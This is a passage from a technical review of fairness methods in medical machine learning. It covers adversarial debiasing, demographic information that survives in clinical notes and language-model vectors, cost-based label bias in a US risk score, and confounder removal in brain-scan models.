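| Bedfordshire, overall false positive rate | 19.7% | 22.1% | 30.9% |

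The adversary reduced four of the six spreads and increased two. In Bedfordshire, the spread fell from 0.059 to almost zero, but the adversarial model found only about one more case there than the ordinary network. If one group had eight cases, finding seven instead of six could by itself account for that drop.

The overall false positive rates also weaken the claim that improving fairness barely reduced performance. Of every 1,000 uninfected patients, the model trained with an adversary wrongly flagged 24 to 36 more than the ordinary network did, and the model trained with reinforcement learning flagged 93 to 119 more. AUROC does not show this increase because it does not depend on the classification threshold.

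### Later tests on patient records

*Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial debiasing on 33,721 intensive-care patients in Boston, using an adversary that received the representation. For predicting death, AUROC was 0.93 both with the adversary and with a plain model that averaged embeddings from three types of data. The average gap in error rates across ethnicity, age and insurance was 9.9 percentage points with the adversary and 6.9 with the plain model. The gap was also larger with the adversary for long stays and for mechanical ventilation. The paper promotes a rival method, which had a suspicious AUROC of 1.00 for predicting long stays from the first 24 hours of data. The inputs may have revealed the outcome, so the results for long stays deserve little weight.

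Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*. Among Florida patients with one type of heart failure who later died or returned to hospital, the ordinary model missed Hispanic patients 1.22 times as often as White patients. Adversarial debiasing reduced this ratio to 0.99, with some loss in AUROC. They give no uncertainty interval for either ratio.

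*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results can depend on which patients are in the test set. The main test set included nine people over 50 with diabetes. The adversarial model found seven of them and the baseline found five, but the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups grew from 10 to 22 percentage points. When the team repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data, the gap shrank in three, grew in one and stayed the same in one. The dataset had only 768 patients, and the team chose the adversary's weight using the test set, so the study provides little evidence about whether the method works for diabetes.

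The results also depend on the model's random starting weights. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* trained the adversarial model from 100 different starting points and kept the version with the best combination of performance and fairness. A hospital that trains the model only once is unlikely to do as well.

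## Clinical notes: group membership that survives in the wording

A representation Z can still contain the protected attribute A after an adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training. Elazar and Goldberg showed this on tweets in 2018. After training ended, they froze the network, trained a new classifier on Z, and recovered the attribute. Hospital notes raise the same problem, because many words in them besides "she" or "Black" vary with a patient's sex or race.

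### Recovering an attribute with a new classifier

Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding whether its author was Black or White. The race labels were estimates based partly on the words in the tweets, so the language was unusually revealing of those labels. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

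An encoder processed each tweet word by word and produced Z. One small network predicted sentiment from Z, while an adversary predicted race, with a gradient reversal layer between the adversary and the encoder. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. The team repeated the test with gender and age, and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user.

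| Task and hidden attribute | Accuracy of new classifier, no adversary in training | Accuracy of new classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended within about four points of 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0%, seven points below the new classifier's. With 10,000 test tweets, chance would rarely shift the accuracy by more than one point. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. Adversarial training had therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about race. Sentiment accuracy had fallen from 67.4% to 64.7%.

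### Why a defeated adversary does not prove removal

Suppose Z consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for everyone. The second is +1 for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and −1 for everyone else. An adversary that has learned to use only the first number gives everyone the same score and is right half the time. A new classifier would learn to use the second number and be right 60% of the time.

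Adversarial training may fail to remove that second number, for the following reasons:

1. The adversary's accuracy measures how well its current weights work. Removal requires that no weights would work.
2. The encoder receives its training signal through the adversary's current weights. Here the weight on the second number is zero, so changing that number would not affect the adversary's loss, and the reversed gradient does not push the encoder to remove it.
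3. The adversary would begin to use the second number in later steps, but the encoder also changes at every step. By the time the adversary has adjusted, the information may have moved elsewhere in Z.
4. The new classifier trains on a fixed Z, so it has time to find whatever information remains.

Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers also recovered race from the tweets the encoder had trained on, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had hidden race only in those tweets. The tweets that the classifiers classified most consistently contained rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom during training for the adversary to remove their link to race. Clinical notes are full of rare words, such as the names of drugs and uncommon diseases.

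Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task. When the team linked sentiment to race in the training data, the new classifier's recovery of race reached 60.6% with the standard adversary and up to 69.4% with larger ones.

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, object more generally to treating group information as removed when a chosen adversary or probe fails to find it. Their method expands Z into many cosine functions, like those in Louizos and colleagues' penalty, finds the directions in which the group averages differ, and deletes them. This avoids relying on a changing adversary or probe, but the guarantee covers only differences that the chosen functions capture, unless further assumptions about the data hold.

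### A language model trained on hospital notes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, ran a similar check on a medical version of BERT, a type of language model that learns by predicting words hidden from a passage. They started with SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database.

They first tested models by having them fill in blanks. In one example, SciBERT completed a sentence about where staff sent a violent patient, filling in "hospital" if the patient was described as white and "prison" if the patient was described as black. To test for bias systematically, the team wrote templates about eight topics, such as diabetes and HIV, and left a blank for a male or female word. They adjusted each word's probability for how likely the model was to predict that word regardless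 of topic.

SciBERT's scores for male and female words differed significantly on two of the eight topics. After the model was trained on hospital notes, they differed significantly on seven, all in favour of male words. Men were the majority of patients for most topics, but women made up 51.6% of those with mental illness, so the model was not simply reproducing the proportions of men and women with each condition.

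The second test covered 57 prediction tasks. One was predicting death in hospital, and the other 56 were predicting each of 28 diagnostic labels, once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note. The team froze the language model and trained a separate classifier for each task. They then repeated everything with a version of the language model trained against an adversary that predicted gender.

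| | Ordinary model | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a significant gender gap in true positive rate | 13 | 9 |
| Tasks with a significant gender gap in true negative rate | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks with a significant gender gap in positive predictions | 25 | 25 |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.867 | 0.860 |
| AUROC of a new network predicting gender | 0.917 | 0.867 |

The adversary reduced predictive performance only slightly and removed little information about gender. The drop from 13 gaps to 9 is weak evidence of greater fairness. With 57 tests, about three gaps would look significant by chance, and only 6 of the original 13 remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Adversaries for language, ethnicity and insurance gave similar results. For example, the number of tasks with a significant gap in true positive rate between Medicare patients and others rose from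 33 to 34.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the adversary, a three-layer network, was too weak for a model as large as BERT. It may also have mattered that the adversary received a summary vector only from BERT's last layer, while the classifiers used summary vectors from the last four, so three of their four inputs were never directly trained against the adversary. The training task also worked against removing gender information, since knowing the patient's gender helps a model fill in "he" or "she".

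### Race in notes that never mention it

Developers could instead delete revealing words before training. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how well this hides race in nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York, all recorded as Black or White. They deleted explicit racial terms from both sets of notes. In the New York notes, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that revealed race.

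Models that only counted words could still predict race, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Deleting common words about skin from the Boston notes lowered the AUROC to 0.76. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73.

Some of the words that predicted race reflected differences in disease. "Sickle" and "asthma" predicted that a patient was Black, and both conditions are more common in Black patients. Other words may reflect differences in care. "Bruising", "reddened" and "rash" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may miss them on darker skin, though the notes alone cannot prove it.

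Staff may also record symptoms unequally, and hiding race from a model cannot recover symptoms missing from the notes. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.8 million notes from a large US hospital and found less attention to pain in notes about Black and Asian patients than in those about White patients.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to read ten redacted notes each and judge the patient's race from each note. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This supports the claim that people cannot easily spot the clues, but it does not show that the model did better on the same notes. The team had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50%. The best models also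 used all the notes from a patient's stay rather than a single note.

The team used real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients to simulate how clues to race left in redacted notes could affect treatment. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that needed treatment, then made treatment less likely for Black patients who had it. A model trained on the redacted notes and the condition recommended treatment less often for Black patients. When the treatment gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was about 3 points. When the training gap was 30 points, the recommendation gap was nearly 10.

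The need for treatment was equal in both groups by design, so the words in the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing race. Removing all information about race would have been the right remedy here. With real patients, developers do not know whether need is equal, and the same words may also indicate who is ill.

### A chain of proxies in one patient's notes

Adam and colleagues' word counts show why deleting a single clue to a patient's race is not enough. After the word "Black" is deleted from a married woman's notes in the Boston data, other wording can still indicate her race. For example, the notes might call her a "difficult stick", meaning that nurses had trouble getting a needle into a vein, and mention "family members" but never a "husband".

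| Clue | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain "difficult stick" | 2.40% | 1.09% | 2.20 |
| Notes contain "family members" | 22% | 14% | 1.57 |
| Notes do not contain "husband" | 50% | 36% | 1.39 |

The first row covers all patients and the other two cover married women. If the groups are the same size and the clues occur independently within each group, the odds that this patient is Black are 2.20 × 1.57 × 1.39 = 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%.

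If a developer deletes "difficult stick" from every patient's notes, the other two clues still give odds of 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%. Deleting only "family members" leaves 75%, and deleting only "husband" leaves 78%. The clues probably overlap, which would make the true probabilities less extreme, but a full set of notes contains far more than three clues. Nurses may also record vital signs, and Velichkovska and colleagues could partly distinguish Black from White patients using vital signs alone.

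Each deletion can also remove useful clinical information. The next nurse needs to know if a patient's veins are hard to reach, and whether a patient has a husband at home may affect when she can leave hospital.

### Deleting gendered words

In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off for gender. They scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. On a set of about 1,300 clinical documents, BERT scored 0.94 at predicting the patient's gender.

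The team then deleted 20 obviously gendered words. After one pass through the training data, BERT scored −0.06, no better than guessing. After ten passes it scored 0.88. Clinical BERT, a version trained on hospital notes, rose from 0.00 to 0.56. A developer who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that the deletions had hidden gender. A chance-level score from a new classifier is therefore also unreliable if it has not trained for long enough.

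In the much larger MIMIC-III data, Minot and colleagues ranked words by how much their use differed between notes about men and notes about women. The list included family words such as "husband" and medical ones such as "hysterectomy". Deleting the top 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the total difference, cut the score for gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The score fell to about zero only when they deleted words accounting for nearly 80% of the difference.

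Light deletion had little effect on predicting diagnoses. For atrial fibrillation in men, the score stayed at 0.48 after the first 268 words were deleted. The heaviest deletion lowered the scores for most of the ten diagnoses by 5% to 40% of their original values. The classifier for urinary tract infection lost all its predictive power, though it had scored only about 0.2 before deletion. Women made up 61% of patients with that diagnosis, so gendered words were partly legitimate evidence for it.

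*Leveraging Temporal Trends* similarly reports that a method for removing gender information from medical word embeddings, rather than from text, did worse on clinical prediction than a model that kept it. The study's own method kept gender information and improved predictions for both women and men.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive methods train a network to give similar representations to chosen pairs of records and different representations to all others. In *Debias-CLR*, Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to 2,429 hospital stays by 1,200 heart-failure patients in Chicago. They turned each stay's diagnoses, procedure reports and vital signs into 2,136 numbers, using Clinical BERT for the text.

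To hide gender, they selected the half of these numbers that best predicted it. For each woman's record they made an altered copy in which those numbers took the average values for men, and they did the reverse for each man's. The loss for a record with representation z is

−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ)]

Here z⁺ is the representation of the altered copy, sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ is a constant. The sum covers z⁺ and the other records in the batch. The loss falls as z moves closer to z⁺ and away from the rest, so the network learns to ignore the difference between a record and its altered copy. The other half of the numbers is the same for the record and its copy, so this training does not directly discourage the network from using any clues to gender that remain there.

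Agarwal and colleagues measured bias by how differently the two groups' representations were associated with 12 types of heart disease. For gender, the score fell from 0.8 to 0.3 for diagnoses and from 0.4 to 0.2 for procedures. The best accuracy for predicting a long stay barely changed, from 76.0% to 76.5%.

The bias score is poor evidence of removal because, like Lz in LFR, it compares only group averages. It was also unstable before any debiasing, with values of −0.4, 0.6, 1 and −1 for ethnicity and procedures when the team used 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the data. The reported improvement from −1 to 0.3 could therefore be largely noise. Training classifiers to predict gender and ethnicity from the debiased representations would have been a better test. The team's classifiers had predicted gender with 70% accuracy and ethnicity with 86% before debiasing, but the team does not report repeating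 the test afterwards.

### Current language models

Hospitals now use much larger language models to summarise notes, and may store the models' vectors for search or monitoring. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* tests whether an adversary can hide race in such vectors. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write hospital summaries, and attached an adversary to the vector for the last word-piece of the input. Chance accuracy for predicting race is 0.20.

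The table's second column shows how well a linear probe recovered race from that vector, and the third shows how well a separate language model recovered it from the generated summaries. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the clinical concepts in the generated summaries matched those in the clinicians' summaries.

| Adversary's weight | Race from the vector | Race from the summary | Match in clinical concepts |
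|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.287 | 0.159 |
| 0.02, stopped early | 0.203 | 0.299 | 0.163 |
| 0.02, full training | 0.227 | 0.291 | 0.155 |
| 0.10, full training | 0.232 | 0.207 | 0.036 |
| 0.50, full training | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.000 |

When training was stopped early, the probe performed almost at chance, and a non-linear probe did little better, at 0.206. But this vector had revealed little about race to begin with, and most of the leakage returned with further training. The team chose the stopping point using separate validation data, so the early result was not simply the best of many test results.

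A linear probe recovered much more from a second vector in the same model, the average over all the word-pieces in the input. It predicted race from this average with an accuracy of about 0.32, even in the version that had nearly passed the first test. When the team trained a stronger adversary on the average itself, the lowest accuracy they reached on validation data was 0.308. Gender also became harder to recover from the last vector but remained easy to recover from the average.

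Clues scattered through a long note may be harder to remove than a few concentrated ones. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that another open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, stored a patient's gender in a small part of its internal activity but spread race more widely. This could explain why race survived in the average, but not why gender did.

Telling the model to stay neutral on race did not help. The probe still reached 0.234 on the last vector, and 46% of the summaries contained terms such as "race" or "racial identity", apparently because of the instruction.

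Race was easier to predict from the summaries than from the last vector. Predictions from the clinicians' own summaries had an accuracy of 0.298, about the same as predictions from the summaries written by the version stopped early, so a hospital that protects the vector but releases the summary still discloses information about race. Larger adversary weights brought accuracy on the summaries close to chance, but by then the summaries had lost most or all of their clinical content.

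## Health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

The adversaries described so far treat the recorded outcome, Y, as correct. If Y is a poor measure of what matters, a model can predict it accurately, meet a fairness criterion and still direct care away from people who need it. Researchers call this label bias when the errors in Y are systematic, for instance when they affect one group more than another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known medical case, a commercial risk score that used future spending as a measure of need.

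### A risk score for extra care

US health systems used the score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing attention and primary care appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year. The patient data, X, came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label, Y, was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling the others above the 55th.

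Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap did not depend only on how doctors recorded diagnoses.

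The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the team suggests other causes for the lower spending, including poor transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

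To estimate the effect on programme access, the team simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This probably overstates what a real model could achieve, because the simulation used actual illness counts, which a model would have to predict, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold.

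### Changing the label

The team then trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
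| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness. Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

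The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that better labels can correct this kind of bias without a technique that removes the link between the predictors and race.

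A count of chronic illnesses is still an imperfect label because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that clinicians' judgement and limited resources can also affect diagnostic labels. If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the new models still underestimate their needs.

### A perfect prediction of a biased record

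An invented example shows why an adversary may not correct a biased label. Two groups each contain 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. A hospital labels patients as ill if their care costs more than a certain amount. It labels no well patients as ill, but it correctly labels 180 of the ill patients in group 1 and only 120 in group 2, where people have less access to care. A model then predicts these labels perfectly.

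| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Marked ill in the records and flagged by the model | 180 | 120 |
| True positive rate, measured on the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, measured on the records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the truly ill whom the model finds | 90% | 60% |

The model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, yet it misses four times as many ill patients in group 2 as in group 1. An adversary that receives Ŷ and Y could not detect this, because once Y is known, Ŷ gives no further information about a patient's group.

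Equalized odds would penalise even a model that correctly identified every patient as ill or healthy. Among patients recorded as healthy, it would flag 20 of 820 in group 1 (2.4%) and 80 of 880 in group 2 (9.1%). The flagged patients are ill, but a developer who has only the records would count them as false positives and see a gap between the groups.

Demographic parity could narrow the real gap. Suppose the model still flags 300 people, but now 150 in each group. It finds 75% of the ill in group 1. It flags the 120 marked patients in group 2 and 30 others from that group. If all 30 are ill, it also finds 75% of the ill there. If it picks them at random, it finds about 61%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to between 0 and 14, but the model finds no more ill patients in total, and much of the change comes from missing more of them in group 1.

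Equal flagging helps here only because illness is equally common in both groups, which no one could tell from the records alone. The same records could also be accurate, in which case 180 people are ill in group 1 and 120 in group 2. The next table gives the share of ill patients found in each group in both cases.

| Patients flagged | If 200 and 200 are ill | If 180 and 120 are ill |
|---|---|---|
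| 180 and 120 | 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| 150 and 150 | 75% and 61–75% | 83% and 100% |

If the records are accurate, flagging both groups equally misses 30 ill patients in group 1 and sends 30 well patients in group 2 for treatment. A developer who has only the records cannot tell which column applies.

In the real data, demographic parity would have worsened the bias against Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score already selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. If an adversary had made the scores independent of race, their share above that threshold would have fallen to about 12%. The share needed to be higher than 17.7% because Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients.

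### Constraints and omissions that can help

Some fairness constraints can compensate for certain kinds of label bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that training with equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates across groups, can recover the best classifier for the true outcome even when many positive cases in one group are labeled negative. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the labels are not too noisy and that the other group is large enough. Equalized odds and demographic parity do not recover this classifier under such broad conditions.

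The invented example suggests why. A model that finds everyone who is ill has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups when measured against the records, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds because the ill patients whom the records missed count as false positives. But a model that copies the records also satisfies equal opportunity. Equal opportunity can favour the better model only if the features do not reveal which ill patients the records missed. When the records are medical costs, the features often do reveal this, since last year's spending helps predict who will spend little next year.

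Leaving out such features is another option. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that omitting a feature generally improves predictions of the true outcome if, among patients alike on the other features, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. For example, of two patients with the same current health, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but may be no sicker.

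They tested this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. One model predicted cost from 150 features, including race, age, sex and past spending. A simpler model used only the 128 features that described current health. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more patients who later had at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients.

This result supports removing some information about race when the label is biased. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues chose features based on how they expected each to relate to illness and to spending, whereas an adversary would remove anything that reveals race. That includes diagnoses such as diabetes, which was almost three times as common among the Black patients in the original data and is a good reason to offer extra care.

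### A benchmark based on medical visits

A teaching example for AIF360, the toolkit that includes LFR, uses a similar label. It uses data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government survey, to choose people for care management. The label is 1 if a person's medical visits, nights in hospital and home health visits add up to at least 10. The protected attribute divides people into non-Hispanic White people and everyone else. In the training data, everyone else is about half as likely as non-Hispanic White people to have a label of 1.

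Reweighing, one of the methods, gives some training examples more weight so that race and the label are no longer linked. With logistic regression, it raises the second group's rate of positive predictions from 43% to 75% of the White rate and lowers balanced accuracy from 0.776 to 0.754.

A benchmark like this can show whether a method narrows a gap in predicted use of care and how much accuracy it loses in predicting that use, but not whether the method directs help to sicker people. Even the loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model that correctly identified ill people who rarely see a doctor would score worse on this label. The survey also covers diagnoses and self-rated health, so researchers could check, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, whether people with the same prediction are equally ill in both groups.

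### Mislabelled scans

Label bias also affects medical images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. How much such errors harm a group depends partly on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell a patient's group from an image.

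Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* with the formula

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) P(A = a | X)

The prediction for an image is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. Suppose an image indicates a 60% chance of disease, but a quarter of the positive cases in group 2 have negative labels, so the chance of a positive label in that group is 45%. If the model can identify the group from the image, it predicts 60% for a patient in group 1 and 45% for one in group 2, and at a threshold of 50% it flags only the first. If it can't identify the group, and the groups are equally large, it predicts 52.5% for both patients and flags both.

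The team tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUROC for identifying the group ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. The team changed 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative and tested the models on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any combination with an AUROC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as the AUROC increased, while the other group lost little.

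*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* tested an adversary that hides the group from the model on the same 11 combinations. It found little benefit when the labels were wrong, although the results above suggest that hiding the group should protect patients from biased labels. The adversary helped more when the team corrupted one group's images instead, but only if the group was easy to identify. The test conditions also favored the adversary, because the team could measure performance on the original labels. A developer who has only biased labels would see any improvement on the true outcome as extra errors.

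In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured how much a clean set of validation labels helps. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in 192,090 mammograms from scanners by three manufacturers. A model could tell perfectly which manufacturer's scanner had produced an image. In each experiment they chose one manufacturer and changed the labels from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of its patients in the second-densest category. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10% on validation data. The table shows the true positive rate for the affected manufacturer, measured on the original labels.

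| Manufacturer with wrong labels | Share of images | All labels correct | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

For Hologic images, most of the harm came from how the threshold was set. When the model correctly flagged a mislabelled image, the software counted it as a false positive, so it raised the threshold until the model missed almost half of the dense cases. Correcting the validation labels prevented this without changing the training data. It helped the two smaller groups much less, because Hologic images largely determined the threshold for all groups. Stanley and colleagues simulated the errors and grouped patients by scanner, so the effects for race or sex may differ.

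### Choosing between labels

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recommends asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. If true outcomes are too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting them for a smaller sample and using it to test which features to include.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical aid called AEquity. It takes patients with the same label and trains a network to compress and rebuild their records, separately for each group. It then uses how quickly the errors fall as the sample grows to estimate how many patients the network needs to learn each group's pattern. A large difference between the groups' estimates suggests that the label selects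 different kinds of patients in each group.

They applied the method to 1,024 records from the health-cost data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a log₂ scale, or about 40% in sample size. With chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. Using about 3% of the data, the method therefore favoured the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be fairer.

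AEquity can only compare labels that developers already have, and similarity between groups does not prove that a label is right. A disease may take different forms in two groups, and a label that misses the same kinds of patients in both would look fair. The label with the smallest difference may also suit a different clinical question. In a US health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller difference between Black and White people for death within five years than for death within one year, but a hospital deciding who needs urgent care may need the one-year prediction.

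## Brain scans and skin images: links created by how the data were collected

Even when the label accurately measures illness, an attribute may predict it only because of how researchers chose the patients. This is the strongest case for removing information about the attribute, because the link will not exist among the patients the model is later used on.

### Why removal can help outside the study

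In this invented example, a study includes equal numbers of older and younger people. Because of how the team recruited them, 75% of the older participants and 25% of the younger ones have the disease. A sign on the scan appears in 75% of ill people and 25% of well people, whatever their age. An ordinary model uses both age and the sign, and estimates a disease risk of 90% for older people with the sign, 10% for younger people without it and 50% for everyone else. A model that cannot detect age estimates 75% for people with the sign and 25% for people without it.

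| AUROC | New patients from the same study | Patients among whom age and disease are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Model that cannot detect age | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ordinary model looks better in the study and does worse outside it. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves a general version of this for ideal models with unlimited data. Removing information about A can be both "effective" and "harmless" only if the test population differs from the training population. Removal is effective if ordinary training would have kept the information, and harmless if Z still predicts Y as well as X does in the test patients. Ordinary training keeps information about A only if it helps to predict Y in the training data. If the test patients come from the same population, the information helps there too, so removing it makes predictions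 worse.

### Training the adversary on one outcome group

A confounder is a variable that affects both the scan and the outcome and so distorts the link between them. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, tried to remove confounders from brain scans and hand X-rays. In their first task, a network had to detect HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 controls. The patients averaged 51 years old and the controls 45.

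The network has an encoder that computes Z, a predictor of Y, and an adversary that guesses the confounder, A, from Z. The encoder and predictor minimise

L_P + λ · corr(A, Â)²

Here L_P is the prediction loss, Â is the adversary's guess and λ is a weight, set to 1. The adversary trains to raise the correlation. If the encoder changed Z so that every guessed age was ten years too high, the average error would rise, but the guesses would still rank people correctly by age. The correlation would stay the same, so the change cannot lower the penalty.

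The adversary trains only on the controls so that the encoder isn't penalised for keeping signs of HIV. A perfect marker of HIV, for example, would be 1 for every patient and 0 for every control. Because the patients are older, this marker would have a correlation of about 0.22 with age if the groups were equally large, so an adversary trained on everyone would penalise the encoder for keeping it. Among the controls, the marker is always 0 and carries no information about age, so the encoder can keep it. The aim is class-conditional invariance, in which Z has the same distribution at every age among people with the same outcome, but the training enforces this only for controls.

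The second task was to predict sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was a score for pubertal development, which was higher in girls. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on everyone and on a subset in which the two outcome groups had the same distribution of the confounder. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Task | Training | Everyone | Matched subset |
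|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Ordinary | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| HIV | Adversary on controls | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Sex | Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Sex | Adversary on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Sex | Adversary on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Sex | Adversary on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The ordinary models lost about three points on the matched subsets, which suggests that they had used the confounder. For HIV, adversarial training prevented this loss, and its advantage on the matched subset was statistically significant. A new adversary trained on the controls' final features could barely predict age (a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model's features).

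The breakdown by age is less reliable. Among younger people in the matched subset, the ordinary model found 36% of HIV patients and the adversarial model found 63%. But the published figures imply that the adversarial model correctly identified 75% of younger controls and 88% of older ones, yet only 73% of all controls. These three percentages are hard to reconcile.

For sex, training the adversary on everyone also closed the gap between the two columns, but only by making the model worse. Training it only on boys worked best. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to puberty scores, which covered the full range among boys but were rarely low among girls. Even so, the gain over ordinary training on the matched subset was only 1.2 points, or about five of 400 adolescents.

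### Testing whether encoded age causes unfairness

A model can encode age without using it unfairly. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a test for unfair use. They attached a second output, which predicts age, to a network that detects findings on chest X-rays. Both outputs use the same Z. The software multiplies the gradient from the age output by a chosen number before passing it to the layers that compute Z. A positive number makes Z encode more information about age, zero gives ordinary training, and a negative number gives gradient reversal, which makes Z encode less.

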